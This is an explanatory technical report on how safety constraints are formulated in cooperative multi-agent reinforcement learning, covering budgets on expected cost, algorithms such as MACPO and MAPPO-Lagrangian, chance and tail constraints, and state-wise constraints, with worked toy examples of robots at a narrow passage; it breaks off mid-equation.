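# Safety constraints in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the problem is formulated and what keeps it from real-world use

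## Shared rewards, joint actions and the need for constraints

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn one common reward. An agent is anything that makes its own decisions, such as a warehouse robot, a drone in a swarm, or the controller of a traffic light or of one part of a power grid. Safe versions add constraints that the team must respect while it earns the reward. For instance, no two robots may collide, or the voltage on a line must stay within a band. These constraints make the learning problem much harder, and researchers disagree about what a constraint should require.

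### One agent with a budget

Reinforcement learning begins with a single agent and its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and two things follow: the agent receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

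$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate from experience which actions lead to high reward. This already makes safety difficult, because trying a disastrous action is the most direct way to learn that it is disastrous.

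One could try to handle safety inside the reward, by subtracting a penalty for every violation. Somebody then has to choose the size of the penalty, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that a weighted sum of this kind needs tuning and guarantees nothing about the constraint. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It leaves the reward alone and adds a separate cost function $c$, which might be 1 whenever a robot enters a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise, together with a limit $d$, the cost budget:

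$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

A policy that meets every constraint is feasible. To find the best feasible policy, most algorithms put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and it folds the constraint into a single expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

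For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward at each step. The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy using the current $\lambda$, measures the cost, and then raises $\lambda$ if the cost exceeds the budget or lowers it (never below zero) if the cost is below the budget.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and no cost. Its budget is an average cost of 0.25 per trip. If the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost, is below 4, the fast route scores higher, and if it is above 4, the slow route does. At exactly 4 the routes tie, and the best feasible policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, for an expected reward of 7. This policy is random, which Altman's theory allows for, because a deterministic policy may be unable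 to use up the budget exactly. The budget holds only on average, so on one trip in four the robot incurs a cost of 1, four times its budget.

In the toy case, the right penalty weight also makes the value of the penalized problem equal to the best value under the constraint; both values are 7. The difference between them is the duality gap, and Kushwaha and colleagues report that, in general, it is zero for one agent under mild conditions. This result requires that the agent can mix its policies in any proportion, which a team of separately acting agents cannot always do. Even for one agent, it describes only the end point of learning. While the weight is still too low, the agent can keep violating the constraint, and if the weight starts too high, the agent learns slowly.

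### Several agents, one reward

A Markov game extends the single-agent setting to several agents. All the agents act at once, and their combined choice, called the joint action, determines the next state and the rewards. Each agent has its own reward in a general Markov game, but in a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so they differ only in what they see and control.

Since the agents' interests don't conflict, the whole team can be treated as one large agent that picks joint actions. Zhang and colleagues observe that single-agent algorithms carry over if the agents act as one coordinated decision-maker. One problem with this approach is the number of joint actions. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, nearly ten million, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five.

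The other trouble is that team members rarely see the same things. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, models this with the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent receives only a local observation $o_i$ and has to act on its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. A joint policy gives the probability of each combination of actions. When every agent draws its action separately, from its own history, the joint policy becomes a product:

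$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

This is a product policy, in which each agent randomises independently of the others. The loss of shared information also makes the problem harder to compute. According to Amato, the computation needed for an exact solution grows polynomially with problem size when the problem is fully observed, but roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case for a Dec-POMDP. Practical methods therefore look for approximate solutions.

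The most common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn with shared information but act on their own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. In the typical arrangement it presents, a critic, which is a function that estimates how good a situation is, may use the full state and every agent's actions during training. Each policy $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ uses only its own agent's observation, so the policies can run without the critic after training. Amato traces the idea back to work on team decisions in the 1950s and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has defined it formally.

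*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the shared information usually comes from a simulator. A constraint on the distance between any two drones is easy to check in a simulator that holds all their positions, but in flight no single agent can evaluate it alone, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. The team also learns to avoid collisions in simulation, so the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in the simulator and on the physical system, applies to a policy's safety as much as to its performance.

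### Two robots at a narrow passage

A small example, made up for this report, illustrates the difficulty with teams. Robots A and B arrive at opposite ends of a narrow passage. Each decides once whether to wait (0) or enter (1), without seeing the other's choice. The team's reward is as follows.

| | B waits (0) | B enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits (0)** | 0 | 1 |
| **A enters (1)** | 3 | 4, with a collision |

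The reward can represent the value of the goods dispatched, 3 for A's load and 1 for B's, with no deduction for damage. The safe joint actions, with A's choice written first, are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The best of these is (1,0), in which A enters, B waits and the team earns 3.

The shared reward rises by 3 if A enters, whatever B does, and by 1 if B enters, whatever A does, so two competent learners trained only on this reward will both enter and crash. A single controller choosing for both robots could prevent this with a penalty for collisions. If the penalty exceeds 1, sending both robots is worth less than 3, so the controller sends A alone.

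Safety is harder to ensure when the robots act separately, because neither has an action that is unsafe on its own. Entering is safe if the other robot waits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, make the same point with two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction without knowing about the other. Separate lists of permitted actions for each robot cannot reproduce the set of safe joint actions. Allowing both robots to enter or wait permits a collision, while forbidding B to enter rules out (0,1), which is safe because A waits.

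Splitting the cost of a collision into a part for A's action and a part for B's does not help either. The three safe joint actions must all have zero cost, so each robot's part must be the same whether it enters or waits, and entering together then has zero cost too. Kushwaha and colleagues name collision avoidance as a typical constraint that does not decompose into a sum over agents. A team constraint is a constraint of this kind, which applies to the agents' joint behaviour without specifying which agent is responsible. In a physical example from *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), several robots carry one rigid payload, and if the payload hits an obstacle, the crash is hard to attribute to any one of them.

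Randomising independently makes things worse. Suppose A enters with probability $p$ and B independently enters with probability $q$. The expected reward is $3p + q$ and the probability of a collision is $pq$. If each robot flips its own fair coin, the team earns 2 on average and crashes a quarter of the time. If both robots could see one shared coin, with A entering on heads and B on tails, they would also earn 2 on average but never crash. The shared coin prevents crashes by correlating the robots' choices, which no product policy can do. A fixed convention that A always enters is better than either, but the robots have to learn it during training.

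During training, each learner also changes the conditions the other faces. Suppose A enters only one time in ten early on. B finds that entering leads to a collision one time in ten and learns to enter regularly. Meanwhile, A learns that entering earns more reward and starts doing it nine times in ten. Entering is now nine times as dangerous for B, though neither B's behaviour nor the passage has changed. Zhang and colleagues call this non-stationarity. It breaks the assumption behind single-agent convergence proofs that the environment follows fixed rules. They grant that agents who ignore the issue and learn independently can still do reasonably well in practice. That may be good enough for rewards, but an outdated estimate of danger is more serious than an outdated estimate of reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists non-stationary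 learning among the open difficulties with constraints that couple agents.

The passage game lasts a single step, so it cannot show delayed harm. In longer tasks, an action can be harmless to everyone at first and cause trouble later. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting pedestrians, but the traffic that follows can create hazards soon after. An agent that accounts only for its own immediate costs will miss these hazards.

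### The claim, and three meanings of "safe"

In *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control* (*IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, 2024), Gu, Huang and colleagues claim that a lack of safety considerations limits a wide range of real-world multi-agent applications, and that "merely a few studies" consider the safe version of the problem. They propose a method for cooperative games and test it in simulation and on robots.

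The claimed shortage of real-world systems dates from 2024 and can be checked against the literature, but it is harder to establish that missing safety is the cause. The abstract states this cause as the premise of the work. Other possible explanations are that simulators do not match the machines, agents cannot observe enough, or joint action spaces grow too fast. If missing safety is the main obstacle, teams of agents that learn to respect constraints should start to appear outside the laboratory, whereas their continued confinement to simulation would point to another obstacle.

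It is also not obvious what counts as having safety, because researchers have formulated it in at least three ways.

- **A cumulative constraint** limits the expected total cost of an episode, as in the constrained Markov game of Gu and colleagues, so that a budget of 0.01 collisions per crossing would tolerate one crash in a hundred at the passage.
- **A state-wise constraint** must hold at every time step, which rules out (1,1) altogether and, as *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) explains, also means reckoning with states that are safe now but from which no joint policy can keep the team safe for ever.
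- **A shield** is a component outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, as in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), and at the passage it would turn (1,1) into a safe joint action such as (1,0) whatever the robots had learned.

These three approaches partly overlap, since a shield usually enforces a state-wise constraint. The two differ in whether the policy itself has to be safe or another layer compensates when it is not. This choice affects performance. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, describe a trade-off between existing learned methods, which perform well but lack theoretical guarantees, and methods from control theory, which enforce safety but often make the agents overcautious and inefficient.

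## Safety as a budget on expected cost

Most algorithms for safe multi-agent learning use a cumulative constraint, which makes safety a budget on expected cost. Lagrange multipliers, which enforce this kind of limit, are the main strategy in the literature, according to *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023).

Setting a budget has several advantages. Anything measurable can serve as a cost, such as collisions, minutes above a voltage limit or litres spilled, and a designer can set several budgets at once, each in its own units. An engineer can judge whether one collision per thousand crossings is acceptable, but a penalty weight of 37 is hard to interpret. The agents learn from the costs they observe, so they don't need a model of the dynamics (equations that predict how the system will move). Because the multiplier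 combines cost and reward into one signal, standard learning algorithms work with almost no changes.

Tabas and colleagues point out that a stricter constraint, keeping the system inside the safe set at all times, is too difficult and in some cases too conservative when chance affects how the system moves. If a strong enough gust can push any drone into its neighbour, no policy satisfies a flat ban on collisions, so the ban gives a learning algorithm no way to prefer a careful policy to a reckless one. A budget on expected collisions can still allow the careful policy and rule out the reckless one.

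### The constrained Markov game

Gu, Kuba and colleagues extended the budget to teams in 2021 with the constrained Markov game. There are $n$ agents, a state $s$, a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ and a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ that all the agents share. Each agent $i$ also has one or more cost functions $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, with a limit $c^i_j$ on each. The team looks for the product policy $\pi$ that solves

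$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and cost } j.$$

With one agent this is the ordinary constrained Markov decision process.

The reward depends on all agents' actions, but each cost depends only on the state and the agent's own action. Gu and colleagues defend this as realistic because an action's immediate effects are local and other agents suffer from it later, as when a car runs a red light. These later effects pass through the state, so agent $i$'s total cost $J^i_j$ still depends on every agent's policy.

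The collision in the narrow passage can still be represented under this restriction by making it a state, which is necessary because its cost cannot be split into a part for A's action and a part for B's. If both robots enter, they reach the state "both in the passage" one step later, and each then incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does next. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-step delay reduces the cost by one per cent. Gu and colleagues' own benchmark tasks need the same adjustment, because their costs depend on where a robot's body is after the step, and that depends on all the agents' actions.

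Other researchers formulate the problem differently. Zheng and colleagues use a single cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team, with one limit per episode. In *DeCOM*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues, the agents maximise the expected team-average return under constraints.

### Improving the team one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues' first algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), is a trust-region method. It changes the policy only slightly at each iteration, so that data gathered under the old policy remain reasonably representative of the new one.

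With several agents, changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose A enters the passage 50% of the time and B 10% of the time, so that they collide on 5% of crossings, and the limit is 10%. Each agent now calculates how often it can enter, assuming the other won't change. A can raise its rate to 90%, which would mean collisions on 9% of crossings, and B can raise its rate to 20%, which would mean 10%. If both make the change, they collide on 18% of crossings.

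MACPO therefore has the agents update in turn, in a random order. The basis for this is an identity about advantages. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average from the same state. For agents taken in the order $i_1, \dots, i_h$,

$$A_\pi^{i_{1:h}}(s, \mathbf{a}^{i_{1:h}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} A_\pi^{i_j}(s, \mathbf{a}^{i_{1:j-1}}, a^{i_j}).$$

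Each term is what agent $i_j$ adds, given the actions of the agents before it in the order. At the passage, if both robots flip fair coins to decide whether to enter, the average reward is 2. If both enter, the reward is 4, an advantage of 2. A's entry raises the expected reward from 2 to 3.5, and B's then raises it to 4, so the two terms are 1.5 and 0.5. The sum telescopes, so the identity holds for any reward function and any order. If each agent in turn finds a change with a positive term, the terms add up to a gain for the team.

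That would settle matters if the team kept visiting the same states, but a new policy leads to new states. Each agent therefore works with a surrogate, an estimate that takes the states from the old policy and the actions from the new one. For cost $j$ of agent $i$ and a candidate policy $\bar\pi^i$, the surrogate is

$$L^i_{j,\pi}(\bar\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a^i \sim \bar\pi^i}\big[A^i_{j,\pi}(s, a^i)\big],$$

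where $\rho_\pi$ records how often the old policy visits each state, with earlier visits weighted more. The surrogate is wrong to the extent that the policies differ, and Gu and colleagues bound the error:

$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_{j,\pi}(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, M^i_j.$$

Here $M^i_j$ is the largest size, positive or negative, that the cost advantage $A^i_{j,\pi}$ reaches anywhere.

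The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The superscript "max" means it is taken at the state where the policies differ most. The sum covers all agents because a change in any agent's policy can steer the team into states that are costly for agent $i$.

When an agent's turn comes, it does the following.

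1. It works out how far it may move without breaking anyone else's limit. For each constraint of each other agent, it divides the remaining slack by $\nu$, and it takes the smallest result as its radius.
2. Within that radius, it keeps only the policies whose bound on its own cost stays under its own limit, after allowing for the changes that earlier agents have already made.
3. Among those, it picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward minus a penalty for distance. The penalty has the same form as the one above, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages.

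In step 3, the agent can always keep its current policy, which scores zero, so it never does worse than zero. This leads to the theorem that the expected return $J(\pi_k)$ never decreases from one iteration to the next and every cost stays within its limit. The guarantee requires the first policy to be safe, because negative slack makes the radius in step 1 negative, although Gu and colleagues' pseudocode permits an unsafe start.

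The guarantee also comes at a price in speed. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty coefficient is

$$\nu = \frac{4 \times 0.99}{(0.01)^2}\, \max|A| = 39{,}600 \, \max|A|.$$

If the largest cost advantage is 1 and the team has a full unit of slack, the agents' divergences can total at most $1/39{,}600$, or about 0.000025, unless the surrogate cost falls. A robot that enters the passage half the time could raise that to about 50.4% of the time, provided that no other robot changed its policy. The limit could be even tighter, because with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, advantages can in principle approach 100.

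### From the theorem to the program

Training a neural network at that pace is impossible in practice, as is evaluating a divergence at every state of a walking robot, so the implemented version of MACPO replaces the exact quantities with estimates.

| | In the theorem | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in policy** | largest divergence over all states, with a heavy penalty | average divergence over sampled states, with a fixed cap |
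| **Advantages** | exact | estimated from samples by neural networks |
| **Bound on cost** | surrogate plus distance penalty | linear approximation of the surrogate, no distance penalty |
| **What a policy sees** | the full state | the agent's own observation |

In the simulated walking tasks, Gu and colleagues cap the divergence at 0.0065, about 260 times the figure in the example above. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other a maximum, but a cap of 0.0065 would let the robot at the passage go from 50% to about 56% in a single update.

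Within the cap, each agent solves a small optimisation problem. The reward and the costs are linear in its network's parameters, and the divergence is quadratic. The agent then tries the resulting step and keeps shrinking it until, on the sampled data, the objective improves and the constraints hold. Because the problem is only an approximation, the step can land on an infeasible policy, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. For a single constraint, MACPO then applies a recovery step,

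$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha^j \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $b$ is the gradient of its cost, $H$ describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction, $\delta$ is the cap, and $\alpha^j$ is the shrinking factor. The step heads straight for lower cost and ignores the reward. Since the cap keeps each change small, Gu and colleagues expect a feasible policy to be within easy reach.

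One of the approximations weakens the protection that taking turns was meant to give. After each agent's update, the program multiplies the advantage by the ratio of that agent's new to old action probabilities, so that the next agent optimises against its teammates' new behaviour. The published pseudocode applies this correction only to the reward advantage, so each agent still checks its cost against its teammates' policies from the start of the iteration, which is the mistake that took the two robots from 5% to 18%. The radius and the distance penalty prevent this in the theorem, but in the program only the cap limits the damage until the higher cost shows up in the next batch of data.

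The later journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, therefore presents the practical algorithms as approximations to the theoretical solution. Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix that sampling error, local approximations and finite step-size searches prevent the practical updates from guaranteeing safety on every trajectory. The exact theorem would not guarantee this either, because it limits only the average cost.

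The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives up the inner optimisation problem and puts a price on cost. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that keeps updates small by removing any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, in this case 20%. In place of the plain reward advantage $A$, agent $i$ uses

$$A^{(\lambda)} = A - \sum_u \lambda_u \,(A_u + d_u),$$

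where $A_u$ is the advantage for its cost $u$, $d_u$ is the amount by which that cost exceeds its limit, and $\lambda_u$ is the Lagrange multiplier. In the pseudocode the multipliers start from zero at each agent's turn, and the program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the prices, five times in the experiments. The method is simple to write and avoids the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it takes less computation than MACPO on most of the challenging tasks, but does not guarantee hard constraints. Five rounds may be too few to find the right price, and Gu and colleagues concede that early in training the constraint problem can go unsolved for this reason. (Whether prices settle at a safe optimum when several agents learn at once is a harder question.)

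### What the algorithms achieved

Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among several agents. In one task, two or more agents move the legs of an ant-like robot to take it along a corridor, and the team incurs a cost of 1 at each step that the body is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. In another, the agents move the joints of a running "half-cheetah", and incur a cost of 1 whenever it is within 9 metres of a moving bomb. In a third, two robot arms must fit a peg into a hole without touching a forbidden area. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also tested three methods with no constraints: IPPO, in which each agent learns alone; MAPPO, in which the agents share a critic; and HAPPO, which updates agents in turn as MACPO does. Each result covers five random seeds.

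MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought the cost close to zero on all these tasks, even from unsafe starting policies, while the unconstrained methods kept violating the limits. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. On the harder ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian even earned more than unconstrained MAPPO, but the two differ in more than the constraint, since MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in turn and MAPPO does not. HAPPO also updates its agents in turn, so it is a fairer baseline for measuring how much reward is lost to the constraint, and neither safe method beat its reward on any task.

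The limits were 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer ant with more segments, and 5 for the half-cheetah. A cost near zero under a limit of 5 leaves most of the budget unused. Using the rest might not have increased reward on that task, but HAPPO's higher scores make it at least as likely that the safe methods fell short of the best feasible policy.

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian did less well in later comparisons by other groups. Zheng and colleagues had three agents push a shared package around obstacles, and counted the episodes in which the package reached the goal without touching anything. With one obstacle and six seeds, the success rate was 0% for MACPO, 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 8.8% for unconstrained MAPPO, which did best mostly because it reached the goal much more often. MACPO never reached the goal, and still hit the obstacle in about nine episodes out of ten. In a traffic task, where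 the agents had to keep a city centre below its capacity, both constrained methods cut violations as far as Zheng and colleagues' own method did, but completed only 47.6% (MACPO) and 42.5% (MAPPO-Lagrangian) as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO.

The poor results on the package task may partly reflect how safety was measured. A budget on expected cost allows violations in individual episodes, so an algorithm with a low share of violation-free episodes can still meet its budget. This does not explain MACPO's failure to reach the goal.

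Researchers also disagree about which method is too conservative. *Co2PO* (2026) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian enforces its constraints reliably but is overly conservative, with MACPO somewhere between it and the unconstrained methods. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) instead reports that MACPO is overly conservative and that the Lagrangian methods are prone to instability when safety requirements are tight. All three of these later papers promote a competing method, so the baselines may have been tuned less carefully than the new methods. Still, the near-zero costs of 2021 do not seem to transfer to new tasks without additional work, and a guarantee that held for the running program would depend less on the task.

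### An allowance for collisions

The passage example shows what a budget permits when the optimisation is perfect. A enters with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, and the team may have at most 0.1 expected collisions per crossing:

$$\max_{p,\,q}\; 3p + q \quad \text{subject to} \quad pq \le 0.1.$$

Along the curve $pq = 0.1$ the reward is $3p + 0.1/p$, which is largest at one of the two ends. It is 3.1 at $p = 1$ and 1.3 at $p = 0.1$, so the best policy has A always enter and B enter one time in ten. If no collisions were allowed, the best reward would be 3. Correlating the robots' choices, for example with a shared coin, cannot earn more than 3.1 under this budget.

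Since A always enters, there is a crash whenever B enters. Crashing on one crossing in ten is part of the team's policy, because each crash delivers B's load and earns one extra unit of reward, and the budget allows it. Any limit $d$ up to 1 gives the same pattern, with a reward of $3 + d$. One can fairly blame the reward table for leaving out the damage, but designers add constraints because they don't trust themselves to weigh damage correctly in the reward.

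A limit of zero would forbid collisions outright, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. But both algorithms need slack below the limit. In the theoretical version of MACPO, a team exactly at a limit of zero has a radius of zero, so no agent can change its policy, even in a safe direction. In the basic multiplier method, the multiplier rises with every observed violation and never falls, because no cost can be below the limit. Frequent violations early in training therefore make the team permanently overcautious.

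### Constraining the probability or the tail

Some researchers who work with budgets accept that an average is a weak notion of safety and change what they average. Tabas and colleagues do this most explicitly. They study agents with individual rewards and a shared constraint, but their argument about the constraint concerns only the joint policy, so it also applies to a team with one reward.

They describe safety with a function $C(x)$ of the state $x$, which is zero or less when the state is safe and grows as the danger does. The usual method uses $C$ itself as the penalty, which enforces

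$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,C(x)\,] \le 0.$$

The occupation measure $\mu$ gives the probability of finding the system in each state at a random time step, with early steps more likely to be chosen than late ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight, so a danger that arises late in a long run has little effect on the average. The average also lets caution at one time offset recklessness at another. Ignoring discounting, nine steps one unit inside the safe region cancel one step nine units outside it.

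Tabas and colleagues keep the multiplier method and alter the penalty. To limit the probability of a violation, they replace $C(x)$ with

$$\mathbb{1}[\,C(x) \ge \alpha\,] - \delta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the violation reaches the tolerance $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The expectation of an indicator is a probability, so the same algorithm now enforces $\Pr[C(x) \ge \alpha] \le \delta$. This is a chance constraint.

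To limit how bad the violations are, they use a different penalty,

$$[\,C(x) - \alpha\,]_+ - \delta,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This puts a ceiling on the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of $C$ over the worst $1 - \beta$ share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le \alpha + \frac{\delta}{1 - \beta}.$$

Two teams can have the same expected cost but different CVaRs. If one always incurs a cost of 1, and the other incurs 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, both have an expected cost of 1, but at $\beta = 0.9$ the first has a CVaR of 1 and the second a CVaR of 10. The ceiling is tightest when $\alpha$ equals the threshold where the worst outcomes begin. Nobody knows this threshold in advance, so Tabas and colleagues estimated it by training once with $\alpha = 0$ and measuring the result.

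Experiments compared both penalties on two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region, with five training runs for each setting. For the chance constraint, the target was a 10% probability of exceeding the tolerance, and the modified penalty enforced this better than the usual one. For CVaR, the modified penalty brought the ceiling to its target, while the usual penalty gave an overly cautious policy with low risk and low reward. A budget on the average can therefore be too lax or too cautious. The same simulations also tested learning the value of the reward and the value of the cost separately, then combining them using the current multiplier, because a single estimate of the combined value goes out of date whenever the multiplier changes. In the chance-constraint experiment, learning the values separately gave safer policies throughout training with either penalty.

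These constraints restrict more than the average of $C$, but they guarantee less than their names suggest. The probability in the chance constraint refers to a randomly chosen step, so a team that breaks its limit at one step in every hundred meets a 1% constraint even though every long run contains violations. Gu and colleagues' benchmark tasks already have a constraint of this kind, because each step has a cost of 0 or 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 1 on the discounted total is a limit of 1% on the weighted share of time in danger. The passage example has only one step, so its budget of 0.1 is also a chance constraint. A tail constraint can be stricter. If the worst tenth of crossings may average at most 0.5 collisions, B may enter only one time in twenty, which gives a reward of 3.05, but each entry still causes a collision.

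*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) goes further towards a strict rule by combining average constraints like the budgets above with peak constraints $c_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \ge 0$, which must hold at every step. The agents share one reward. To handle both kinds of constraint with one learning algorithm, CMIX subtracts a large constant $K$ from the reward, and from the quantities in the average constraints, for each peak constraint that the team breaks. It also turns the objective into a constraint by requiring the return to reach a target, which the algorithm adjusts as it learns. This leaves only average constraints, and the agents look for the policy that maximises the smallest margin among them.

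CMIX was tested on a grid game, in which agents try to get past moving blockers without stepping into traps, and on a simulated radio network of 30 to 60 vehicles, with limits on both each vehicle's delay and the average delay. After training, peak violations were very close to zero in both. Two versions of CMIX met the average limit in the vehicle network. In the grid game, one met it and the other exceeded it slightly. Ordinary cooperative algorithms with no constraints earned more reward but broke the limits. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a decentralised algorithm for the same peak and average constraints.

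Reward can still outweigh a peak constraint in this form. If the team breaks the constraint on one step in a thousand and $K$ is 100, the average penalty is 0.1 per step, and a policy that gains more than that from the violations scores higher than it would without them. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough penalty makes the two problems equivalent. This is right in the limit, but their program uses a fixed constant, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that CMIX has no theoretical analysis guaranteeing safety. The penalty also applies only when a limit is broken, so an agent gets no separate warning that a violation has become unavoidable and has to learn this from the penalties that follow.

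## Safety as a condition at every moment

Control engineers usually require a limit on collisions to hold at every step of every run, not just on average, because ninety-nine harmless runs do not make up for one in which a robot injures somebody. Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan take this view in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*. Their example is driving, where vehicles must avoid collisions under all circumstances and performance comes second.

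Budgets on discounted cost have a further weakness in long tasks. Suppose that a team is certain to collide at step 500 and at no other time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the collision adds

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

to the discounted cost, so the policy meets a budget of 0.01. The same goes for a single certain collision at any step from 459 onwards. The budget looks like an allowance of one collision in a hundred runs, yet it permits a collision in every run if the collision comes late enough. Counting costs without a discount over a fixed episode closes this loophole.

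Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) claim in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that real robotic applications always require zero violations. This is hard to dispute for collisions, but it is too strong for some other constraints, since a voltage that leaves its allowed range for a second may do no damage.

### States that are already lost

A team can become unable to avoid an unsafe state well before it reaches one, so forbidding unsafe states is not enough. For example, two robots are driving towards each other along a corridor. They are 10 metres apart, and each can brake at 2 m/s². At 4 m/s, each robot needs $4^2/(2 \times 2) = 4$ metres to stop, so if both brake at once, they stop 2 metres apart. At 5 m/s, each needs 6.25 metres, or 12.5 between them, so they cannot avoid colliding. A rule that checks only the current distance cannot distinguish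 the two cases. Even at 4 m/s, the robots are safe only if both brake, so whether a state is safe depends on the joint policy.

Li and Azizan build this into their definition of a state-wise-constrained cooperative Markov game. The agents share a reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, and the next state is $f(s, \mathbf{a})$, with no element of chance. A constraint function $h(s)$ is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the two robots, $h$ could be the gap between them minus the smallest gap allowed. The ideal problem is

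$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_t) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } t \ge 0,$$

where the expectation is over starting states. From a doomed state this problem has no solution, and a learner that chases reward there is optimising something ill-defined. To find out which states are doomed, Li and Azizan use the safety value function, which looks for the worst moment on the whole path that follows from a state:

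$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \inf_{t \ge 0} \; \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The states where $V_h^\pi(s) \ge 0$ form the controlled invariant set of the policy $\pi$. A team that starts in this set and follows $\pi$ stays safe forever. For the policy "both brake", the two robots are in the set at 4 m/s but not at 5 m/s.

There is a discount factor $\gamma_h$ here too, but it cannot hide a late collision. If $h = -1$ at step 500 and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the safety value is about $-0.0065$, which is tiny but still negative. The discount serves a computational purpose. It makes the recursion

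$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \gamma_h \min\big\{h(s),\; V_h^{\pi}(f(s, \pi(s)))\big\}$$

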